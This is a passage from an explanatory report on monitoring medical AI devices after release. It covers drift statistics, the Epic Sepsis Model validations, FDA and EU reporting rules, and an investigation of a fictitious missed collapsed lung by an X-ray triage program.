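One common measure is the population stability index. The hospital sorts films into bands by some property, such as average brightness, and compares the share in each band with the share in a reference period:

index = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of reference films in band i, aᵢ is the share of recent films, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the new X-ray machines produce brighter films:

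| Brightness | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 × ln(0.333) = 0.220 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 × ln(0.900) = 0.005 |
| Bright | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 × ln(2.250) = 0.203 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

In credit scoring, an index value above 0.25 is considered a large shift, but this rule of thumb does not account for sample size. If the hospital used ten bands and checked a single day's 33 films, chance alone would often push the index above 0.25.

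A high index shows that the films have changed, but not that the program has become worse. Version 1.1 trained on films from the new machines, so it may read them well. The FDA also recognises that a factor such as data drift doesn't always raise concerns about harm to patients. The index could also stay low when the program has become worse. For example, a damaged detector could add a faint line to every film, which could cause the model to make errors without altering the average brightness. The hospital can track more properties, but each one adds false alarms. Ten independent measures that each give a false alarm in 1% of months would together produce about one a year.

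### Control charts

A control chart plots a figure over time and raises an alarm when the figure moves further than chance would normally explain. Version 1.1 should flag about 116 of 1,000 films each month. The standard deviation, which measures the usual variation, is √(1,000 × 0.116 × 0.884), or about 10. Engineers often set the limits three standard deviations from the average, which gives 86 and 146 flags here. If nothing changes, the count will cross a limit about once in 30 years.

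This chart is good at detecting extra false alarms. If specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the expected number of flags rises to 165 a month, and the chart has about a 94% chance of detecting the change in the first month. It is almost useless for detecting missed cases, because a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70 removes only four flags a month.

The hospital has to count misses to detect a fall in sensitivity. A cumulative sum chart suits small numbers because it accumulates evidence from month to month. Each month, the hospital adds the number of misses to a running total that starts at zero, subtracts 3, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. Three is halfway between the two misses expected at a sensitivity of 0.90 and the four expected at 0.80. If the program misses 4, 5 and 5 collapsed lungs in three successive months, the total goes from 1 to 3 to 5.

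If there are 20 collapsed lungs a month and the alarm is set at a total of 4, the chart gives a false alarm about once in ten years. On average, it detects a fall in sensitivity to 0.80 in about four months and a fall to 0.85 in about a year.

### Checking calibration

A model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the disease occurs. Among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the disease. To check this, the hospital groups patients by predicted risk and compares the average prediction in each group with the proportion who have the disease.

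Many products give scores that aren't risks. Version 1.1 flags films that score at least 0.46, yet fewer than one flagged film in six shows a collapsed lung. The manufacturer would first have to convert the scores into risks, using films with the usual proportion of collapsed lungs. The hospital could then add up the risks for a month's films to get the expected number of collapsed lungs. If that number is 20 and radiologists report 35, something has changed, though the comparison doesn't show whether the disease has become more common or the scores have shifted.

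### Why sensitivity takes months to measure

The number of films with a collapsed lung that the hospital needs in order to estimate sensitivity p to within a margin w, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ w²

For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, n is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or about 138 films showing a collapsed lung. At 20 a month, the hospital needs seven months to collect them. A margin of 0.02 would take about 864 films and more than three and a half years, by which time the manufacturer would probably have released several new versions. The same calculation for specificity gives 138 films without a collapsed lung, which the hospital takes in about four days.

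A seven-month average can also hide a recent fall. If sensitivity was 0.90 for five months and then dropped to 0.70 for two, the average is still 0.84, above the 0.80 that the safety case requires.

Pooling results is the most direct way to shorten the wait. Twenty similar hospitals together see about 400 collapsed lungs a month, so they could collect 138 in about ten days. Pooling works well for a fault that affects every site, such as a bad release, but badly for a local fault, because if sensitivity at one of the 20 hospitals falls to 0.70, the pooled figure falls by only 0.01. The manufacturer should therefore monitor the pooled figure and a separate chart for each hospital.

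A radiologist can find errors in the routine reports by rereading a sample of films without seeing the flag or the original report. But a random sample of unflagged films is an inefficient way to find missed cases. Version 1.1 leaves about 884 films a month unflagged, and two of them show a collapsed lung, so a sample of 100 will contain neither about 80% of the time. The hospital would do better to review most of the films that score just below the threshold and a small share of the rest, then weight the results to allow for the uneven sampling.

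Proxy signals, such as the number of flags, the share of unanalysed films or how often radiologists disagree with the program, are available within a day and help catch installation errors and faulty machines. They can't replace comparing the program's output with the diagnosis, because all of them could look normal while the program misses twice as many collapsed lungs.

### Diagnoses that arrive late or never

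The X-ray program is easier to monitor than most because a radiologist reports on every film, usually within hours. When a program predicts an illness months ahead, the hospital has to wait for the outcome to learn whether the prediction was right. The FDA points out that the professional who uses such a prediction may not be the one who sees the patient afterwards, so nobody may notice that it was wrong.

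Even when the diagnosis exists, it may be in free text. Tzanis and Klontzas (2025), in *ReclAIm*, suggest that software could extract diagnoses from radiology reports. The extraction has to be very accurate when the disease is rare. Suppose the extraction software wrongly reads 1% of the 980 reports without a collapsed lung as positive. That adds about ten false cases to the 20 real ones, and the program will have flagged only about one of those ten. Measured sensitivity would drop from 0.90 to about 0.64, although the program had made no new mistakes.

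Missing diagnoses cause a different distortion if the program influences who gets tested. If doctors order a confirming scan only after the program flags a patient, nobody looks for the cases it missed, and its measured sensitivity will be close to 1 however low its true sensitivity is.

### When an alert changes the outcome it predicted

When staff act on an alert and prevent the event it predicted, the program's measured sensitivity can fall. Suppose that 100 patients in a year would develop septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, without early treatment. A program warns staff about 80 of them, and early treatment prevents shock in 40 of those 80. The record then contains 60 cases of shock, 40 with a warning and 20 without, so measured sensitivity is 40 ÷ 60, or 67%, although the program flagged 80% of the patients in danger. If staff had prevented shock in all 80, the record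 would contain only the 20 cases the program missed, and measured sensitivity would be zero.

The 40 patients whom treatment saved from shock are labelled "no shock" in this record, so a model retrained on it learns that similar patients are at low risk. It then warns staff about fewer of them, so treatment comes later and some develop shock. The X-ray program largely avoids this problem because the collapsed lung is visible on the film before the program flags it.

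Adam and colleagues simulated a feedback loop in which false alarms cause the outcome they predict. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and doctors therefore give palliative care instead of treatment, the patient may die and the prediction will look correct in the record. The researchers used data on 31,269 intensive care patients, about 10% of whom had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it, they changed the patient's label from "survived" to "died". They then updated the model on the altered data and repeated the process.

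When doctors always trusted the model, the false positive rate kept rising from 0.20 over 50 updates. The area under the ROC curve stayed stable and so did not reveal the problem, much as in the sepsis experiment by Afdideh and colleagues. After each update the researchers reset the alarm threshold to restore the original false positive rate, but this failed because they calculated the threshold partly from wrong labels. The results were even worse when they left the threshold unchanged.

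Updates based only on the newest patients did the most damage, while those that also used the original training data did the least. Retraining on the past year alone was one of the worst methods in these simulations, although earlier research on similar hospital records had recommended it as the quickest way to adapt to a new records system. When Adam and colleagues followed the model year by year, a version that was never updated did better than the updated one if the feedback loop was present, and much worse if it was absent. A manufacturer therefore needs to know whether its alerts influence its labels before it decides how often to retrain.

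The simulation is an extreme case, since few doctors follow every prediction and not every wrong prediction of death comes true. The effect was much smaller when the simulated doctors were more sceptical. Adam and colleagues also reduced it by discarding new cases whose labels the model had probably corrupted. *MLHOps* (2023), a survey of running machine learning in healthcare, recommends considering the model's complexity and choosing the alarm threshold to limit the amplification of errors.

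In theory, the best remedy is to withhold alerts from a random share of patients and study their outcomes. This is hard to justify if the alerts work, and Adam and colleagues doubt that clinicians would accept random variation in a model's output, because two similar patients could get different predictions. A more practical remedy is to keep the data from shadow deployment, when no alert could affect care, and then record whether staff saw an alert for each later patient and what they did next. Developers can then at least separate the labels that an alert may have changed from those it could not have changed.

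### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-studied example of monitoring after release is a sepsis program from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the program at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of only 0.63. The program raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported that the area in other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

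The first version probably performed poorly in part because it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order gives little warning. Epic released version 2 in 2022, with a different type of model that each health system can retrain on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

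*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It compared the health systems at the score threshold where the model detected 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

| Health system | Area under the ROC curve | Score needed to detect 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded from the test |
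|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. But the score needed to detect 60% of cases varied so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected far fewer than 60% of its cases.

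Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of all sepsis cases. The program would have given a usable warning for 60% of the remaining 69.9%, or about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis patients.

The results may also overstate version 2's accuracy relative to version 1. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt doctors to do both. Version 2 was producing the alerts during the study, while version 1 ran silently. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think it is limited, because the rate of sepsis stayed at its earlier level and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1. They could not run both versions silently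 because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, avoided this problem by testing version 2 before any clinician saw its scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. At a threshold of 9, the program detected 82.4% of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to assess 8.7 flagged patients to find one with sepsis. A weekly check found no drift. The health system had about 240 cases a week, so it could complete in a week a check that would take the example X-ray hospital a year.

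Their results also show that a monitoring figure can change when the model hasn't. The area under the curve was 0.89, 0.94 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only patients admitted through the emergency department. Most visits ended in discharge from the emergency department, and the program could easily recognise that few of those patients had sepsis. A hospital that changed its definition or stopped counting discharged patients would see a sudden apparent decline, so it has to settle the definition and the patient group before monitoring begins.

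Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives, but both show that local testing is necessary. Wong and colleagues note that many health systems install such tools without testing them locally.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the main document on monitoring is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance dated 7 January 2025. The agency left it on a lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year. In October 2026, the agency made the final version a top priority for the following 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). No final version appears to have come out since.

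In the draft, the FDA says manufacturers should generally have a monitoring plan as part of their quality system. Yoo and Bailey explain in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that such a plan would cover how to detect and assess changes in performance, find their causes and release corrections. A manufacturer that relies on monitoring to control a risk should include the plan in its application. For a 510(k) device, however, the FDA generally doesn't require a plan unless monitoring is already a condition for that type of device. The agency can set such a condition when it authorises a new type through the De Novo route. So the FDA may never review how the X-ray program's manufacturer watches for a gradual loss of sensitivity.

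The FDA also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, with comments due by 1 December 2025. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, lists topics including performance measures, data sources, triggers for a response, and how people interact with the AI. According to Yoo and Bailey, the agency also asked about practical barriers and incentives. The request created no new duties, and its broad questions suggest that the agency had not settled on a method.

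European device law is firmer, because the Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to collect and analyse data on its device throughout the device's life, following a written surveillance plan. The X-ray program would probably be a class IIb device, so its manufacturer would have to update a safety report at least once a year. The manufacturer would also have to report any statistically significant increase in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefits and risks. These rules apply to medical devices in general and do not specify how to detect drift in a model.

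Article 72 of the AI Act also requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse data on an AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether the system still complies with the Act. The manufacturer must have a monitoring plan, which it can combine with the surveillance plan that device law requires. For medical devices, the monitoring duty starts in August 2028. Under Article 26(5), the hospital must monitor the system according to the instructions for use and inform the manufacturer where relevant. A hospital that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use.

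### Who holds the data and who pays

The manufacturer has most of the legal duties but depends on the hospital for the films and diagnoses. In the United States, HIPAA allows a hospital to give a device manufacturer patient data for surveillance after sale without each patient's permission, but doesn't require it to. The hospital can often send counts instead of patient data. To chart sensitivity and specificity, the manufacturer needs only four monthly counts from each site: flagged films with a collapsed lung, flagged films without one, unflagged films with one, and unflagged films without one. Wong and colleagues used a similar approach, in which each health system analysed its own records and shared only the results.

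Monitoring requires little computing. In *ReclAIm*, a prototype that monitors imaging models, one check took about 20 seconds per model. Most of the work is in establishing the diagnoses against which the program is checked. If a radiologist takes two minutes to reread a film, a monthly sample of 100 takes more than three hours, and someone also has to maintain the link between the program and the reporting software. None of the American or European rules above obliges a manufacturer to pay the hospital for this work. A small hospital with no data team may therefore do little of it, even though its patients may differ most from those in the manufacturer's tests.

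A sensible contract would make the manufacturer pay for the shared software and analysis and make the hospital responsible for accurate local data. The manufacturer can spread its costs over all its customers. The contract should also let the hospital publish its findings. The serious weaknesses of Epic's first version became public because hospitals tested it themselves. A manufacturer that controls all the monitoring data has little commercial reason to disclose a decline in performance.

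### From an alarm to a decision

An alarm is a reason to investigate, and retraining is only one possible response. In Tzanis and Klontzas's test of the ReclAIm prototype, the software retrained a model without any investigation whenever one of several performance measures fell by more than 5%. This happened for 8 of 18 models. But only one of the five image collections was arranged by date. In the other four, the "later" images were a random part of the same collection, so nothing had drifted, yet six of the eight retrained models came from those collections. A fixed limit that doesn't account for chance variation will trigger many unnecessary updates, each with its own risks.

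The hospital and manufacturer should check the monitoring data first, because a broken link or a new report template can look like a failing model. If the data are sound, they can split the results by machine, patient group, software version and date. Suppose the X-ray program's monthly flags rise from 116 to 165, and all the extra flags come from machine 2 after a technician increased its sharpening. Resetting the machine would fix this, but retraining the model would build the technician's mistake into the next version.

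| What the investigation finds | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The software that matches flags to reports has failed | Repair it and recalculate the earlier figures |
| A machine's settings have changed | Restore the settings and recheck the films taken in the meantime |
| Staff are sending children's films to the program | Block those films and retrain the staff |
| Misses have risen on one type of machine | Stop using the program on that machine's films, read them sooner, and consider retraining |
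| Misses have risen everywhere after an update | Consider returning to the previous version |
| Misses have risen everywhere and nobody knows why | Shorten the time limit for unflagged films, and withdraw the program if this doesn't keep the delays within the agreed limit |

If retraining is needed, the new version must pass the same tests as any other before release, and the manufacturer must check whether its PCCP covers the change. If a patient may have been harmed, the duty to report the incident also applies. Neither retraining nor reporting should delay protection for current patients. A restriction on one machine can take effect within an hour, whereas collecting films, retraining and testing may take months.

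The monitoring plan should name the person who can restrict or stop the program and set a deadline for responding to an alarm. Otherwise the hospital may wait for the manufacturer to explain the figures while the manufacturer waits for the hospital to send more films. The person in charge also needs permission to act on incomplete evidence, since a temporary restriction does little harm if the alarm is false.

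## Investigating errors and incidents after the fact

Monitoring tracks averages, so the figures can look normal in a month when a patient is seriously harmed because one film was missed. Suppose a 27-year-old woman has a chest film at the example hospital at 23:40 on 20 August 2026. Version 1.1 does not flag it, and no radiologist opens it until 05:40. By then her lung has collapsed further and she needs emergency treatment. She complains in March 2027, and the hospital and manufacturer have to find out why the film waited six hours.

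### One missed collapsed lung

The hospital starts by protecting the records. It suspends automatic deletion and copies the log, the film, the X-ray machine's settings and that night's staff rota. The manufacturer sets aside its archived copies of both versions, and engineers then work only on copies. Article 89 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to tell the authorities before altering the device during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The hospital can still restrict the program at once to protect current patients, as long as it records what it changed.

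The log records the version's weights (c27a…) and threshold (0.46). Both match the release record, which rules out an installation error. The logged score is 0.39, and an engineer gets the same score by running version 1.1 on the stored film, so the model itself missed the collapsed lung.

The engineer then runs version 1.0 on the film. The film scores 0.57, above that version's threshold of 0.50, so the old version would have flagged it. This alone doesn't show that the update was a mistake. Among the 400 collapsed lungs in the release test, version 1.1 missed 8 that version 1.0 flagged, and flagged 20 that version 1.0 missed. A hospital with 20 collapsed lungs a month should therefore expect the update to lose one detection about every ten weeks and gain one every month.

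Next, the investigators look for similar cases. Neither the woman nor any of the patients on those eight films had a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The investigators go back to all 400 films and record whether a drain is visible on each.

| Test films with a collapsed lung | Flagged by version 1.0 | Flagged by version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 240 with a chest drain | 213 (89%) | 233 (97%) |
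| 160 without a chest drain | 132 (82.5%) | 124 (77.5%) |
| All 400 | 345 (86%) | 357 (89%) |

Version 1.1 improved only on patients whom doctors had already treated, who gain little from a faster reading. On untreated patients it was worse than version 1.0 and its sensitivity was below 0.80, but no acceptance criterion covered them separately. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) shows results from a real pneumothorax model with a similar weakness. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.94 on films with chest drains and 0.77 on films without. The investigators in the example found their pattern by searching for one, so they still have to confirm it on new films.

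They find four causes of the delay:

- **Model.** It missed a collapsed lung on a film that was within the intended use.
- **Data.** Most of the collapsed lungs among the 9,000 films added for version 1.1 had drains, so the model could learn to recognise the tube.
- **Workflow.** The queue software warned nobody when the film had waited four hours.
- **People.** One radiologist was covering two hospitals and read the films in the order in which the queue presented them.

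To judge how much each cause mattered, the investigators ask what would have happened without it. If the program had flagged the film, a radiologist would have read it soon after midnight. If the hospital had kept to its four-hour limit, someone would have read it by 03:40.

The hospital can fix the queue within days by adding a warning at three hours. The manufacturer tells its other customers about the weakness and retrains the model with more films of untreated patients. The sample plan for the program covers retraining only for further X-ray machines, so this update probably needs a new 510(k). A high score on the woman's film would be poor evidence that the correction worked, because the developers may have trained on it. They need to test the model on new films of untreated patients, with an acceptance criterion for that group. The hospital also has to check that waiting times at night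 have fallen. Both parties reopen the safety case.

Each step depends on a record that someone had to keep before anyone knew about the incident.

| Missing record | What the investigators could no longer establish |
|---|---|
| The film exactly as the program received it | Whether the model fails on this film, since another copy may score differently |
| The version and threshold in use that night | Whether the hospital was running the version that passed the tests |
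| The program's score | Whether the program missed the collapsed lung or never analysed the film |
| The delivery entry from the queue software | Whether a flag was lost on its way to the queue, in a case where the program did raise one |
| An archived copy of version 1.0 | Whether the update made a difference |
| The links from the weights to the training films | Why the model came to rely on drains |
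| The time at which a radiologist opened the film | Whether the delay came before or after someone saw it |
| Radiologists' reports matched to the program's outputs | How many other patients had the same kind of miss |
| The staff rota and the length of the queue | Whether anyone could have read the film sooner |

### The medical algorithmic audit

An inquiry works backwards from one patient. The audit that Liu and colleagues propose starts from the program's task and looks for ways in which it could fail, whether or not anyone has complained. They adapted it from a general method for auditing AI, and it has five stages:

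1. **Scoping.** The auditors define the intended use, the effect the program should have on care, and any outcome so severe that it should never happen.
2. **Mapping.** They trace the data and the patient's care from start to finish, list possible failures and rank them.
3. **Collecting material.** They gather test data, earlier evaluations, a description of the training data and, if possible, access to the model.
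4. **Testing.** They look for patterns in the program's errors.
5. **Reflection.** They decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the program, and plan the next audit.

The ranking in the second stage comes from failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for anticipating faults. Auditors score each failure for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives an example in which a model's poor performance on unfamiliar inputs scores 3 for likelihood, 8 for severity and 10 for difficulty of detection. The product is 240, twice the figure for a person misinterpreting the data (3 × 10 × 4 = 120). Liu and colleagues warn that these numbers are subjective. The numbers help auditors decide what to examine first, but they don't measure safety.

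In exploratory error analysis, one of the three parts of testing, auditors look through all the false alarms and misses together for common features. One audit examined a program that detected 95.5% of hip fractures, compared with 94.5% for the best radiologist, according to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022). But the program missed an extremely obvious fracture, and many of its errors involved bones deformed by other diseases. When the auditors labelled all the hips with abnormal bones or joints, they found an error rate of 50% in that group, compared with 2.5% overall.

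Subgroup testing compares the model's performance between groups of patients, such as men and women, and between groups that matter for the task, such as X-rays with and without drains. The second kind often requires new labels, because hospitals don't routinely record such details. With many small groups, some will look bad by chance, so auditors should check a poor result with more data before relying on it. In adversarial testing, auditors deliberately change the input to see what misleads the model. Researchers who did this with a COVID-19 detector for chest X-rays found that the position of the shoulders and the left and right markers could mislead it.

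An audit of the X-ray program could have revealed the problem with drains before the woman came to the hospital. Auditors would also count a correct flag as an error if the model raised it because of the drain, since relying on drains will fail on other patients. But a hospital needs a case inquiry as well as an audit, because an audit of stored films would not reveal that one radiologist was covering two hospitals on 20 August.

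Hospitals can do much of an audit without seeing the code, provided the manufacturer lets them run their own X-rays through the model. Finding people to do it may be harder, because few clinicians have the necessary training. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with the hip fracture audit but don't test whether regular audits reduce harm to patients.

### What the law requires people to report

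The manufacturer can't wait for the inquiry to finish before reporting the woman's injury. Under the American rules in 21 CFR Part 803, it must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, point out that design, labelling and user error can all be factors in a reportable event. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid reporting an injury by attributing it to the radiologist's mistake.

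The EU's device regulation has shorter deadlines. Its definition of a serious incident includes events that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health, so a near miss can count.

| Rule | Who reports | Event | Latest time after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 21 CFR Part 803 | Manufacturer, to the FDA | Death, serious injury or reportable malfunction | 30 days |
| | Manufacturer, to the FDA | Event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 5 working days |
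| | Hospital, to the manufacturer and, for deaths, also to the FDA | Death or serious injury | 10 working days |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | Manufacturer, to the national authority | Serious incident | 15 days |
| | | Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days |
| | | Serious threat to public health | 2 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, as it applies to medical devices | Manufacturer, to the national authority | Breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

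The AI Act also sets reporting deadlines of ten days for deaths and two days for the most widespread or disruptive incidents. However, paragraph 10 of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* limits what medical device manufacturers must report under the Act to breaches of fundamental rights. The manufacturer would therefore report the woman's injury only under device law. If version 1.1 missed collapsed lungs in women far more often than in men, the manufacturer might also have to report discrimination under the AI Act.

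Article 73 has applied in general since 2 August 2026. But medical devices don't count as high-risk until August 2028, so the article should not bind their manufacturers before then. Hospitals will have to tell the manufacturer about a serious incident "immediately", which means within 24 hours under draft European Commission guidance, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

### Why a slow decline may go unreported

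Suppose the X-ray program starts to miss four collapsed lungs a month instead of two. Each miss looks like the ones the manufacturer disclosed when it sold the program. Nobody can tell which two are the extra ones, and most of the misses may cause no injury.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have it. The program is badly calibrated, but no single case reveals this. The American system collects reports about individual events, so Babic and colleagues conclude that it has no way to record drift.

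If a manufacturer finds that a device performs below the level stated in its labelling, it could arguably have to report a malfunction, because the device no longer performs as intended. But someone has to measure the decline first. In Europe, manufacturers must report a significant increase in less serious incidents, which covers part of the gap but also depends on monitoring. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on significant changes in the training data or the conditions of use, and on performance in different groups. Such updates would suit gradual changes much better than waiting for an injury.

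### What the databases of reports and recalls show

Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices to the FDA's public database of adverse events and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. About 91% concerned malfunctions. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports in the paper's table. Babic and colleagues write in the text that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, which contradicts that table.

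The reports often lack basic facts. None gave the location of the event, 32% gave no date and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation. The categories can also mislead. According to both reports classified as deaths, the device was not known to be involved, and an "injury" after a missed heart problem turned out to stem from an analyst's mistake. The number of reports doesn't measure risk, because the database doesn't record how often people use each device and some manufacturers report more diligently than others.

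Other counts vary with the devices and years researchers choose. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports for 36 of 691 devices, including 30 of injuries and one of a death.

Recalls show when a manufacturer acted. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recall events, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. Of these events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance. That share somewhat overstates how early recalls happen, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. Estimates that allow for this still peak early, with 3.4% of devices having a recall in the first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two.

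Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found weaker evidence for such a link. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, including 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the difference was much less certain after the researchers adjusted for other features. Recalls were far more common for products that combine software with hardware (12.1%) than for software alone (2.1%), so some recalls probably had little to do with AI.

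Standalone software may also have few recalls because manufacturers can correct it with an update. Lee and colleagues left out updates that nobody had labelled as recalls. If the X-ray program's manufacturer fixed the problem with drains in version 1.2 and called it a routine improvement, their method would miss the fix. None of these studies separates problems that followed an update from other problems.

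The closest documented case of harm after an update involves TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a February 2026 investigation, found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021. The FDA has since received at least 100, and at least ten describe injuries. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed.

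The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. The reports are unconfirmed, and without figures for how many operations used the system, nobody can tell how much the rate of problems rose. An investigator would need to know which version was used in each operation and replay the same data with and without the AI. No published case appears to have shown in this way that an update to a medical AI model injured a patient.

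### Hindsight, silence and blame

Because of hindsight bias, investigators who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how obvious the danger was. In the example, someone who has seen the later films may conclude that the radiographer who took the first one should have noticed the collapsed lung and phoned a doctor. A fairer test is to mix that film with 30 others from the same week and show them to radiographers who don't know the outcome. To judge the manufacturer, the investigators can check what its staff could have known before the release. The weakness with chest drains was already in the medical literature, so the missing acceptance criterion is hard to excuse.

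Many incidents never reach an investigator. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a systematic review, lists three reasons why hospitals underreport device problems: staff don't recognise that a device was involved, don't know how to report the problem, or work in a culture of not reporting. Babic and colleagues add that doctors who find a triage program useless may ignore it.

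Radiologists could report errors more easily if their reading software had a button that sent the film, score and version. Keeping reports confidential and replying to explain what changed would improve the reporting culture. Under American rules, filing a report is not an admission that the device caused harm. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting near misses too, because another hospital may lack the safeguard that prevented the injury. Regular audits find some errors that nobody reports.

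Blame often falls on the last person who could have prevented the harm, here the radiologist covering two hospitals. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. Investigators can ask whether another competent radiologist with the same rota and queue would probably have done the same, in which case disciplining this one won't prevent the next delay.

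"User error" is often a reason to look at the design or instructions. In Ren and colleagues' study, manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in use. Liu and colleagues warn of the reverse mistake, that hospital staff who don't understand a program may attribute every error to the algorithm. If the example hospital did that, it would wait for a retrained model and still not enforce its four-hour limit for the next patient whose film the program misses.

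## Generative AI and models that a supplier can change

A medical device that uses generative AI, which produces new text or images, can start to behave differently even if its manufacturer has not retrained any model. Many of these devices run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company developed and may host on its own computers. That company can change or withdraw the model for reasons unrelated to medicine.

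As a second fictitious example, suppose the X-ray program's manufacturer also sells a device that drafts radiologists' reports. The device sends each chest film to a supplier's foundation model, along with instructions and some of the patient's history. A radiologist then corrects and signs the draft.

### What can change without retraining

At least six parts of the report-drafting device can change its output. The manufacturer should pin an approved version of each part, meaning that the device keeps using that version until someone releases another, and should log what the device actually used.

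| Part | How it might change | What to pin | What to log for each draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (the standing instructions) | An engineer replaces "any possible collapsed lung" with "any definite collapsed lung" | The approved text and its hash | The full text sent to the model |
| Retrieved documents, such as guidelines and earlier reports | The hospital replaces a guideline | A snapshot of the library, and the search software's version and settings | The passages the model received |
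| Guardrails (filters on inputs and outputs) | A stricter filter deletes a correct warning | The rules, thresholds and any model the filter uses | The text before and after filtering |
| Tools (other programs the model can use) | A program that measures the heart's width gets an update | Each tool's version and permissions | Each request to a tool and its result |
| Memory (notes from earlier use) | The software adds a note after a radiologist's correction | A snapshot, and limits on what the software may add | The notes it read and wrote |
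| Foundation model | The supplier replaces it | A dated version, not a name that always leads to the newest one | The version the supplier reports, and the settings |

Pinning is weakest for the foundation model. If the supplier hosts the model, the manufacturer never receives the weights, so it can't compute their hash and has to trust the supplier's version label.

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of adapting a trained model, partly by what changes and how long the change lasts. Prompts and retrieved documents, for example, change only the model's input. The paper stresses that the technique alone doesn't determine whether a change needs a new submission, which also depends on the device's purpose, its risk and the clinical effect. The one-word prompt change in the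 table could lead to more missed collapsed lungs than retraining would.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is also a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI use a threshold of one third of the original training computation to identify major modifications, but Afdideh and colleagues cite the objection that some techniques can substantially alter a model's behaviour with almost no computation.

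### Why the same film can produce different drafts

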